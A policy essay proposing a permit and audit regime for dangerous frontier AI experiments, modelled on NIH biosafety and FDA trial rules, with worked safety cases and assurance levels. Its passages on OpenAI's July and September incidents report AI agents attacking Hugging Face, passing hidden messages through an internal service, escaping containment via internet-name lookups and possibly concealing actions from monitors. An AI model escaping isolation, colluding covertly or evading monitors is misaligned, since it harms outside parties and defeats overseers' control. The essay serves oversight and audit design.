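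Some experiments need approval from both the NIH director and the institution's biosafety committee. An example is giving a microbe drug resistance that it isn't known to acquire naturally, if that could make a disease harder to control. Cloning the genes for extremely potent toxins needs approval from NIH staff and the committee. Much other work with disease-causing organisms needs only the committee's approval beforehand. For lower-risk work, the researcher only has to notify the committee when the experiment starts, and a large class of routine work is exempt. Growing more than 10 litres of culture also generally requires the committee's approval first.

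A committee inside the institution therefore makes most of the decisions, though at least two of its members must come from outside. This lets NIH concentrate on a handful of experiments. An AI developer's internal sign-off could work in much the same way, but it would need more checking because developers are often competing to sell the systems they review, a pressure that universities rarely face.

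NIH plans to replace the guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, proposes a policy that would cover all biohazards, including unmodified organisms that cause disease, and remove "red tape for low-risk research". Comments closed on 19 October, and the current guidelines apply until NIH finishes the new policy.

Both versions bind institutions as a condition of NIH funding. Frontier developers don't depend on government grants, so an AI regulator would need a statute to bind them. Lingenfelter also describes a new government-wide policy that denies federal support to certain dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which can make a pathogen more harmful. This amounts to a level above full approval, for experiments the government won't fund however good the application is. An AI law could have such a level too.

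### An illustrative workload

To illustrate the scale with invented figures, suppose six developers each file 50 applications a year, and a regulator's assessor needs 15 working days for each one. The regulator would receive 300 applications a year and need 4,500 assessor-days to review them. At 220 working days a year, that is about 20 full-time assessors, not counting managers, lawyers or inspectors for the experiments.

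Now suppose the regulator sorts the same 300 applications into the four levels.

| Level | Applications | Assessor-days each | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 150 | 0.2 | 30 |
| Internal sign-off | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| External audit | 45 | 4 | 180 |
| Full approval | 15 | 15 | 225 |
| **All** | **300** | | **525** |

The number of assessors needed falls from 20 to between two and three. The regulator could spend 60 days on each of the 15 most dangerous experiments, four times as long as before, and still need only five or six people. Since the agency will struggle to hire experts at all, the system is probably workable only with this smaller staff.

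Part of the regulator's time saving comes from shifting work to private auditors, who now do much of the checking on 60 applications. The estimate also assumes that experiments are sorted into the right levels. If developers slip dangerous experiments into the notification level, some of the time saved comes from skipping reviews that were needed.

Averages also understate the staff needed in busy periods. If 60 of the unsorted applications arrived in one month because several companies were preparing new models, they would take 900 assessor-days. One person works about 18 days a month, so the regulator would need about 50 assessors to finish them within the month.

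### A permit for each experiment or a licence for a programme

The regulator's workload also depends on what counts as one application. A developer may run hundreds of variations on a test, changing the tasks or the model's instructions each time. Requiring a permit for each would overwhelm the regulator and encourage people to copy and paste the paperwork. A licence for a whole programme lets the regulator examine the developer's isolation measures, monitoring and staff once.

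Several existing and proposed rules contain parts of a programme licence. *Certified Safe* would let the regulator certify a data centre in advance for models up to a given security level. NIH's draft would require each institution to give a written assurance that it will comply. NIH would have to approve the assurance, which would last four years, according to its comparison of the old and new rules (NIH, 2026). Institutions now register their biosafety committees and update the details annually.

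US drug trials also follow this pattern. To test a new drug on people, a company files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can cover a series of studies of that drug. Under the FDA's rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the company can start a later study once it has submitted the plan to the FDA and an ethics board has approved it. The FDA can still stop the study, but the company doesn't have to wait another 30 days before starting it.

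Experiments under a programme licence can gradually move beyond what the regulator approved. A company might get permission to test one model with 100 agents and, after a year of small changes, be running 10,000 copies of a much stronger one. The licence should therefore specify the strongest model it covers, the maximum number of agents, the tools they can use and the safeguards that must stay on. Anything outside those limits would need its own permit. A test of a developer's strongest model with safeguards off should probably need a separate permit every time, even if the developer has a licence for its other tests.

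### When the regulator does not answer

A new drug trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, which is an order to delay or suspend a study. The FDA can also let the trial start sooner. It can impose a hold if the application lacks enough information to assess the risk, so a company gains nothing by submitting an incomplete application.

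The short deadline affects other parts of the procedure. Companies once asked the FDA to let them exhaust their appeals before most holds took effect. In FDA's *New Drug Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 3*, the agency replied that its hold procedures suit a process in which reviewers have little time to decide.

The FDA's silence doesn't count as approval for one kind of trial, studies of emergency treatments that enroll patients who are in no condition to consent. Such a study can't begin without the FDA's written authorization, though the agency must answer in writing within 30 days, according to the rule reproduced by CustomsMobile. Silence also doesn't count as approval after a clinical hold. Once the company has sent a complete response, the FDA has 30 days to reply, but the trial stays stopped until it does.

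Dangerous AI experiments are more like the emergency studies than like ordinary trials, because they can involve people or companies that haven't consented. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, whereas volunteers in a drug trial have read about the risks and agreed to them.

The choice of default matters more when the regulator is understaffed. If the regulator in the workload example had five assessors and no levels of review, it could get through about 73 of the 300 applications in a year. If no reply counted as approval, the other 227 experiments would go ahead without review. If experiments had to wait for explicit approval, those applications would join a queue that grew every year. Understaffing would then delay developers instead of putting the public at risk, which would at least give some powerful companies a reason to lobby for a bigger budget for the regulator.

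A sensible compromise is to require the regulator's explicit consent for experiments at the full-approval level, but to let those at the external-audit level go ahead if the regulator doesn't respond within a short period. Full approval should still have a deadline for a written answer, and the developer should be able to ask a court to enforce it. Otherwise the regulator could block an experiment by never answering.

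The law must also specify when the review period starts. Developers have a reason to file before they are ready if it starts on filing, but an overworked regulator has a reason to keep finding things missing if it starts only once the application is complete. The FDA is trying a partial solution in its *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026). Companies would submit parts of an application as they finish them, and the 30-day review period would begin with the last part. Outside research institutions would help prepare and check the material, but only the FDA could decide whether a trial begins. The pilot launched on 15 September and took applications until 30 October (FDA, 2026), so there are no results yet.

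The same approach would suit AI. A developer could send evidence about its computers, isolation and monitoring while it was still training the model, leaving only the model's test results for the end. Sending evidence early helps answer the objection about delay, because much of the waiting in drug research happens outside the FDA's 30-day review. In *America Must Address Early Clinical Development*, Mikhail, who runs the FDA's centre for biological medicines, writes that early trials which may take up to two years in the United States take nine months in China. Mikhail attributes some of the delay to ethics review, contracts with trial sites, enrollment and companies' habit of sending too much data because they fear a hold. An AI regulator with unclear requirements would probably get oversized applications too.

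### Hold points and changes to an approved experiment

The initial approval rests on predictions, so a long experiment needs hold points where the developer compares those predictions with the results so far. In *Certified Safe*, the developer would test the model at each checkpoint. If a score fell outside the forecast range, the developer would have to revise its later forecasts, and the regulator might demand stronger security. The regulator could force a pause in an extreme case, such as when a model already matched the best in the world a third of the way through training and seemed likely to improve much further. A pause leaves expensive computers idle, but the checkpoint preserves the model, so the developer doesn't have to start again.

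Developers also change their plans, and the FDA's rules are a useful guide to which changes matter. A company must submit an amendment before it raises the dose or lengthens exposure beyond the current plan, significantly increases the number of patients, or drops a test that monitors safety. The equivalents for an AI experiment are fairly clear:

- using a more capable model, or training the approved one further
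- running many more agents, or running them for much longer
- giving agents new tools, credentials or connections
- removing a safeguard or reducing the monitoring

At the full-approval level, each of these changes should need fresh permission, but correcting a typing error in a task should not. The FDA also lets a company make a change without waiting for approval to remove an apparent immediate hazard to patients, provided the company reports it afterward. AI developers need the same freedom, for example to disconnect an agent that is attacking someone.

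### Independent monitoring committees

Large drug trials often also have a data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians from outside the trial. The committee looks at the results as they come in, including which patients received the drug, while the people running the trial usually can't see this. It can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. In 2002 the organizers of the Women's Health Initiative stopped a trial of combined hormone treatment in 16,608 women on their committee's recommendation, after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5. Breast cancer cases had crossed a limit that the researchers had set in advance, and the overall harm appeared to exceed the benefit.

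The FDA lets most companies decide whether to have a committee, but requires one for emergency research without consent. These studies also can't start without the FDA's written authorization.

A committee for AI experiments would need to work much faster. The July attack peaked over about three days, so a group that met every few months would have learned of it too late to respond. Automatic rules would have to stop the agents first, for instance when one reached an address outside its environment, and the committee would then decide whether to recommend a restart. Embedded evaluators could serve on the committee, since they would already have access to the records. In drug trials, the committee normally advises the company, which makes the decision. For an AI experiment at the full-approval level, the committee should send its advice to the developer and the regulator at the same time,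 so that the developer could not overrule it without the regulator knowing.

### Suspension and expiry

The FDA can impose a clinical hold by telephone and give its written reasons up to 30 days later. It tries to settle the problem with the company first unless patients face immediate and serious risk. A hold can cover one study or several. To end an IND, the FDA normally has to propose termination and give the company 30 days to respond, but it can act immediately if continuing poses an immediate and substantial danger. Its grounds for termination include false statements in the application and studies that differ substantially from the approved plan. AB 1's emergency orders would give California a similar power to stop AI work, but without requiring developers to get permission before they start.

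A regulator can't suspend an approval in response to a problem until it learns of the problem. Drug companies have up to seven days to report an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that they suspect the drug caused, and 15 days for other serious and unexpected reactions. Those deadlines are far too long for software that can copy credentials in seconds. AI approvals should also be suspended automatically after certain events, such as an agent leaving its environment or someone discovering a serious flaw in the isolation software. Under such a rule, OpenAI's tests would have stopped in late May 2026, when one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet, and could not have restarted without the regulator's agreement.

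Approval also needs an end date. The FDA may declare an IND inactive if no patients enter a study for two years, or if every study stays on hold for a year. The company must then submit a new plan and wait up to 30 days before resuming. The FDA may terminate an IND that stays inactive for five years. NIH's proposed assurances would last four years. These periods are much too long for AI, where an approval may describe a model that the company stops using within a year. Six months would be a more reasonable limit for a programme licence, and a permit for a single experiment could expire when the experiment ends. If little had changed, the developer could renew the licence by listing the differences since the last review, and the assessors would only need to check those.

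## The developer's own risk assessment

The auditor and the regulator both start from the developer's internal risk assessment. If the developer leaves out a way the experiment could go wrong, the auditor and regulator may not think to check for it, so the law should specify what the assessment has to cover.

### What the document should contain

The developer should first describe the experiment precisely enough that an inspector could later tell whether the developer ran a different one. For a test of AI agents, the description should state the model version, the number of agents, the running time, the agents' tools and credentials, and any safeguards the developer has switched off. It should also cover the tasks, including any that may be impossible, as some may have been in OpenAI's July test.

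The developer then lists the ways the experiment could cause harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, cites a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as an example of severe harm. The July break-in did far less damage, so an assessment of one experiment should also include smaller harms, such as stolen credentials or damage to another company's systems.

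The evidence about the model has to cover what it can do and what it tends to do. METR (2025) found that developers' safety policies commonly include an intention to test models without underestimating their abilities. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on ability, because better tools and prompts may later bring out more. The most useful evidence about behaviour comes from small trials that resemble the experiment, use the same tools and include some impossible tasks.

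For each safeguard, the developer should report what happened when somebody tried to defeat it. OpenAI now has groups of its strongest models try to break out of its research environments, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. The assessment should then estimate the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, giving a range and the reasons for it. When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as having crossed it. That would be a sensible rule for experiments too.

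The developer should describe stopping conditions in similar detail, including what observation ends the experiment, who or what stops it, and how quickly. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring took less than 15 minutes to detect a research model that had reached the internet, and a person began checking three minutes later. But the company took about two and a half hours to stop the job, and its kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). An assessment with only a commitment to "halt on detection" would have seemed adequate despite these weaknesses. The developer should have to report the results of a recent shutdown drill.

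Finally, a named executive from outside the research team should sign the assessment and answer for its accuracy. The executive needs the authority to refuse to sign. OpenAI's framework assigns legal compliance to two OpenAI companies, one in the United States and one in Ireland, but it doesn't name the individual who would answer for a particular experiment.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing risk work before the final training run, to reduce the burden on the developer. Changing a test environment is also much easier before thousands of agents are due to run in it. The assessment will go out of date, so it should list the foreseeable changes that would make its conclusion unreliable. OpenAI already promises to record such conditions when it judges a model's risks acceptable.

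### A sample safety case

A safety case holds only for the conditions it describes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) both tie the argument to the particular context in which a system is used. For an experiment, that context is the set of limits in the application, so a good case for running 200 agents provides little evidence that running 10,000 would be safe.

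Suppose a developer wants 200 agents to spend three days fixing bugs in copies of open-source programs. The agents need to read documentation, so a filter lets them fetch pages from 40 approved websites and blocks everything else. The developer claims that the chance of an agent getting into any system outside the test without permission is below 1 in 100, the regulator's risk threshold in this example.

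| Argument | Evidence | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| The filter keeps agents away from unapproved systems | The developer's strongest model spent two weeks trying to get past it and failed; engineers also tested every network route they knew of | Undiscovered flaws in the filter's software; search boxes on approved sites might carry data out |
| Agents rarely try to get out | Staff found no attempts in a trial with 10 agents and 20 impossible tasks | 200 agents may behave differently; the model may have recognized that it was in a trial |
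| Staff can stop an escaped agent before it breaks into anything | The monitor caught 45 of 50 staged escapes; in three drills, every agent stopped within a minute | Staff could stage only the kinds of escape they had thought of |

The developer estimates a 1 in 50 chance that at least one agent gets past the filter. The monitor missed a tenth of the staged escapes, so the developer multiplies 1/50 by 1/10 and gets a risk of 1 in 500, well below the threshold.

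But the first figure is mostly judgement, and might reasonably range from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10. The monitor's failure rate might be anywhere from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2, because real escapes may not look like staged ones. Multiplying the two low ends and then the two high ends gives a risk between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 20, the higher of which is five times the threshold.

The multiplication also assumes that beating the filter doesn't make an agent any better at avoiding the monitor. The July incident shows that safeguards can fail together. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service for downloading software components, then reached the internet through the same service, so a weakness in one place defeated both the separation between agents and their separation from the outside world. In the sample test, if an agent able to beat the filter could also avoid the monitor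 half the time, the central estimate would rise from 1 in 500 to 1 in 100, leaving no margin.

The developer could change the experiment instead of arguing about these numbers for weeks. If it stored copies of the 40 websites inside the test environment, it could disconnect the agents from the internet altogether. The agents would miss any pages updated during those three days, which hardly matters for fixing bugs. The developer would need new evidence that the disconnection works, but its case would no longer depend on a filter that has to let some traffic through.

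A regulator shouldn't treat the final figure like a failure rate for an aircraft part. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that AI companies will struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Even without a precise probability, the sample case helps the auditor see that the monitor's performance on unfamiliar escapes deserves more attention than the three shutdown drills.

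### Who does what inside the company

The team that wants to run the test shouldn't be the only one checking these estimates. Banks and many other large companies divide this work according to the Institute of Internal Auditors' "three lines" model. Jonas Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) proposes applying the model to AI companies.

The first line is the team running the experiment. In the sample test, the researchers would build the environment, draft the assessment and keep the agents within the stated limits. The second line is a separate risk function, which sets the method every research team must use and challenges the results. It might reject the 1 in 50 estimate as guesswork, or stage escapes the researchers hadn't seen. The third line is the internal auditors, who report to the board. They check whether the other two groups are doing their jobs, for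 example by picking ten finished experiments and comparing the logs with the assessments.

Schuett argues for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). Internal auditors could find risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. They also work at the company all year, while an outside team may have only days there. An internal auditor comparing incident records across OpenAI's teams would have had a fair chance of alerting the company's leaders to the agents' message board before testing resumed in July.

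Schuett also accepts that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can recognize a bad practice. Finding such people may be the hardest part for an AI company. Few people can judge whether a monitor that reads a model's reasoning will catch a clever evasion, and many of those who can already work on the research teams. Someone who moves from research to audit may have to check a friend's work, or may hope to move back later. Internal auditors may also own shares in the company and so lose money if a delayed experiment hurts its prospects.

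OpenAI's structure only partly resembles the three lines. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions ongoing legal and compliance reviews but no internal audit function. The internal safety teams that six companies promised under the White House accord could strengthen the second line, but a team that reports to the chief executive cannot replace auditors who report to the board.

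### OpenAI's pauses and staged reviews

OpenAI rebuilt much of its process between August and November 2026. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model improves through trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

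In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two reasons for pacing development: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not the company plans to release it. It is unusual for a company's own rule to apply directly to experiments in this way.

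In the September escape, a month later, an agent doing a training task that involved searching for information sent questions to an outside chatbot through the system that translates internet names into addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers of its network. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

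On 18 November the company published a fuller account, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The review covers both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 describes how the protections change:

- In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet count on a model's training to prevent harm. Frontier training runs without an internet connection.
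- In internal deployment, staff use the model for real work outside the isolated environment. The model may have access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, so OpenAI first tests its behaviour and how easily staff can monitor it. Some of these tests replay records of earlier coding work.
- In external deployment, OpenAI adds more safety tests and investigates misuse after release. Outside organisations also test its most capable models.

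The company has also tried to fix the slow shutdown. If the monitor detects that a research model has reached the internet, the job now stops automatically. Staff can also use a central system to stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, even if the researcher's program has no stop function. If the central system fails, the output of frontier models also stops.

These are substantial improvements, but a safety review between stages could still miss a dangerous experiment. The July test took place entirely within the research stage, before the model would have been reviewed for leaving that stage. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at any stage, but OpenAI does not need the group's approval for each dangerous test. An approval system would need an assessment of the test itself, even if the model never moved to the next stage.

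Outsiders can compare the published rules with the incidents OpenAI discloses, and with the "system cards" of test results it publishes when it releases a model. They can't read the internal reviews, and a prototype that never leaves the laboratory may never get a system card. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident, but the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about whether to publish. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun since then, that gives four outside organisations more access.

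### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published more of the argument behind its conclusions. Its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined whether Claude Opus 4, then one of its strongest models, might act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. It was moderately confident both that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. It didn't consider those two points sufficient, so it also analysed the most likely routes to harm one by one. In early 2026 the company made risk reports a regular part of its safety policy, with outside review in some cases.

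A reader of such a report can follow the reasoning and find the weak step. For instance, if the conclusion depends on the model being bad at hiding its actions, a model that hides them better would undermine it. OpenAI's November document explains how the company makes decisions but doesn't give the evidence for any particular decision. Outsiders have to take both companies' test results largely on trust.

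Anthropic's reports assess the risk from a model across its uses. An application to run a particular test would need much more detail about that test, such as the number of agents and the state of the isolation software on the day. The developer could still save work by citing the general report for the model's known behaviour and writing only about what the experiment changes.

### Pressure on the people who write the assessment

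An employee who reports that an experiment is too dangerous may delay a project that colleagues have worked on for months. The employee also depends on the company for pay and promotion. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a company has punished someone for safety work.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of the month. Their jobs were close to the work an approval system would depend on. According to their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Wang had helped lead the company's safety cases programme, Korbak was METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni also worked on that investigation.

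OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but didn't give details, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

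The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. All three deny leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to the press.

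The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company that holds model weights and security secrets has good reasons to dismiss people who mishandle information, and reading an executive's email could be a serious breach. But OpenAI hasn't published evidence that would let anyone test its account. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end METR's work or restrict outside auditors. OpenAI didn't end METR's work; METR is one of the four organisations in the November pilot.

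The dismissals could discourage other assessors even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Korbak and colleagues, who have an interest in saying so, report that former coworkers have become afraid to speak and that employees are unsure what is still acceptable. The worry is plausible, because someone who doesn't know why a colleague was dismissed may decide it is safest to tell an outside auditor as little as possible.

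Stronger reporting lines to the board would help with some of these problems. The head of the risk function could have the right to meet the board's safety committee without the chief executive present, and the company could be required to get the committee's consent before dismissing that person or the head of internal audit. OpenAI already has such a committee, and the three researchers addressed their letter to it, but only after they had lost their jobs. Directors also have a duty to the company, so they may share management's wish to avoid delay.

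The law could also require the developer to send the regulator any written dissent along with the assessment. In the sample test, an engineer who thought the monitor would miss half of all real escapes could say so in a signed statement, which managers could answer but not edit. The regulator would then know which estimate to question first. An assessment with no dissent wouldn't prove that everyone agreed, because some people might be afraid to sign an objection. Regulators should therefore interview a few of the assessors privately before approving the most dangerous experiments.

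Employees who speak in those interviews need legal protection. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. An outside evaluator such as METR isn't on that list, so the provision wouldn't clearly cover conversations like Korbak's. An approval law could add the auditor and the regulator to the list and set written rules on what employees may show them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI.

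A law could require a developer that dismisses anyone who worked on a pending or recent assessment to give the regulator written reasons and supporting evidence within a few days. The regulator could then interview the former employee and decide whether it still trusts the assessment. The law could not forbid every dismissal of a safety researcher, since some researchers will break legitimate rules. A company with good grounds for a dismissal would lose little, because it could show the regulator its evidence without publishing confidential details.

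## The external audit

An external auditor has to find out how much of the developer's risk assessment is true. People use the word "audit" loosely for work that supports very different conclusions. Outsiders may test a model by giving it tasks and reporting what it did. They may review a risk assessment by reading the developer's argument and judging whether the evidence supports it. Or they may audit the organisation by examining whether it follows its own rules, including in areas it would prefer not to discuss.

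Testers can learn little from a model's test score unless they know how the developer prepared the model. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release, it also asked the company to answer an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

An accurate finding about one system can give a false picture of the whole company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An auditor might correctly report that a company's best-known product is well controlled when an internal research model with wider permissions has not been examined. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may also act differently once engineers connect it to tools and let it work for hours. To approve an experiment, a regulator needs a test of the model in the planned setup, a review of the written assessment,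 and some evidence that the company keeps its promises.

### Agreeing the question

The choice of questions can decide an audit's result, and a developer benefits from narrow ones. Before the inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Most were about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI requested the one about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, or whether its planned fixes were adequate.

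Those limits were reasonable for a study of the agents' behaviour. But a regulator deciding whether similar tests could resume would have most needed answers about the safeguards and the fixes. In an approval system, the regulator should therefore write the main questions and let the auditor add others. For the sample test of 200 bug-fixing agents, the main question would be whether the risk is below the threshold of 1 in 100. The auditor should also be free to investigate a problem nobody foresaw when they agreed the questions.

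### Obtaining access

Auditors distinguish three levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets them send it inputs and read its outputs, usually through the kind of interface customers use. Grey-box access adds some internal information and controls, such as samples of training logs and the ability to remove every safeguard. White-box access lets them examine the model's weights and internal activity directly.

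Access to the company matters as much. The auditor needs incident reports, meeting notes, records of who approved what, and permission to talk to staff. Internal criticism is especially useful. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report in 2025, it received an unredacted draft of a critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team, so it could see which objections the company had already heard.

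Companies have good reasons to worry about leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the premises or on monitored devices, and showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team. They also want test environments that the developer can't watch, because a company that sees an auditor's questions can prepare its next model for them. They say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. In an approval system, the regulator would treat the claim the auditor couldn't check as unproved.

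### Checking the evidence

The auditor should start with the raw records behind the developer's figures. In the sample safety case, the developer said its monitor caught 45 of 50 staged escapes. The auditor would recount them from the logs and ask whether the developer had left out any trials. At the assurance level that Brundage and colleagues call moderate, auditors also rerun a sample of the company's tests to see whether staff carried them out as described.

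Even accurate figures may prove less than the developer thinks. If 45 out of 50 is right, the monitor's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 22% (95% confidence interval). The evidence that agents rarely try to get out is weaker. The developer saw no attempts among 10 agents, but that result is compatible with up to about a quarter of agents trying, or around 50 of the 200 in the full test.

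It is harder to establish whether the records are complete. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did and wrote) for cases in which its models got into real outside systems during security tests, and found three. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts that METR had requested, the company discovered a set that its search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth case. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

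Random sampling can miss rare events. If one run in 100 contains an escape attempt, an auditor who reads 100 runs at random still has a 37% chance of seeing none. Auditors should read some runs at random and choose others that look odd, such as those with an unusually long running time or a gap in the log.

### Independent tests and interviews

The auditor should also stage escapes that the developer's staff hadn't thought of. Suppose it stages 20 and the monitor catches 12. The monitor's failure rate is now 40% instead of 10%, and the developer's estimate of the overall risk rises from 1 in 500 to 1 in 125. That is still below the threshold, but only if the developer is right that an agent has a 1 in 50 chance of passing the filter. If the chance is 1 in 10, the overall risk is 1 in 25.

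Auditors interview staff to learn how the written procedure works in practice. An auditor might ask the night-shift engineer what would happen if the monitor raised an alarm at three in the morning, then separately ask the engineer's manager the same question. If one says the engineer can stop the test and the other says the engineer must call a director first, the auditor has found a problem that no test of the model would reveal. Staff should be able to speak without a manager or company lawyer in the room.

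### The developer's reply and the auditor's opinion

A developer should see the draft, because auditors make mistakes and may not know why a log looks strange. But the developer's comments may also soften the conclusion. OpenAI's comments on the July inquiry led to corrections and to changes in structure, emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues stand by their substantive conclusions, but say that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

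An approval system could limit this influence by sending the draft to the regulator and the developer on the same day. The developer would reply in writing, the auditor would correct any errors, and the regulator could see every change.

In the final opinion, the auditor should state what it examined, what it concluded and why, and what it couldn't check. In the sample test, the auditor might report that the monitor works well against familiar escapes but poorly against new ones, that the figure for the filter is mostly guesswork, and that the developer hasn't shown the risk to be below 1 in 100. The auditor should also list the changes that would invalidate the opinion, such as a new model, another version of the filter software or more than 200 agents.

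### The four assurance levels

An audit opinion based on three weeks of black-box testing can read much like one based on a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to keep readers from confusing the two. They also give cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
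|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box use of several model versions, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents and key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic safeguard failures | Abilities that need sophisticated methods to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
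| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Grey-box use of key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; safety cases, decisions and past incidents; staff across departments | Negligence; favourable results picked from a larger set; practice that differs from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
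| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous access; several million dollars a year | White-box use of all models; training data; continuous monitoring; freedom to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; changes that undo earlier findings | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware suppliers |
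| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records across all systems; short-notice inspections; several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, auditors can say they found no glaring problems, but they take most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, though they still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. An AAL-3 conclusion is very likely to be true, but might not satisfy someone who thought the company would exploit any chance to cheat. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy such a sceptic, and could help verify an agreement between rival countries.

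In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues rated the best current practice as AAL-1. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with heavy investment starting soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

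### The level an approval decision needs

The regulator should require AAL-2 for experiments that need full approval. An AAL-1 auditor relies so heavily on the developer's statements that its audit would largely repeat the developer's assessment. It has only black-box access, an organisation chart and a few interviews, so it would probably also have missed the message board that OpenAI's leaders didn't know about before the July attack. An AAL-2 auditor might have learned of it from incident records or from staff in several departments.

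But AAL-2 takes months, and a developer may replace its model in that time. The regulator could solve much of this problem by having the company's general practices audited separately from the details of each experiment, as it could with Illinois's annual audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking slow-changing things, such as management and security, once or twice a year, and using shorter reviews for events such as a new training run. A standing AAL-2 audit could support the company's programme licence, and the same auditor would spend a week or two on each dangerous experiment before it began. An embedded evaluator could do this faster because they would already know how the company works.

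The split also saves money. In the earlier example of six developers and 15 full approvals a year, a separate AAL-2 audit for every experiment would cost at least $15 million, while six standing audits would cost at least $6 million, plus the short checks. Experiments at the external-audit level could rely on the standing audit and a brief AAL-1 check.

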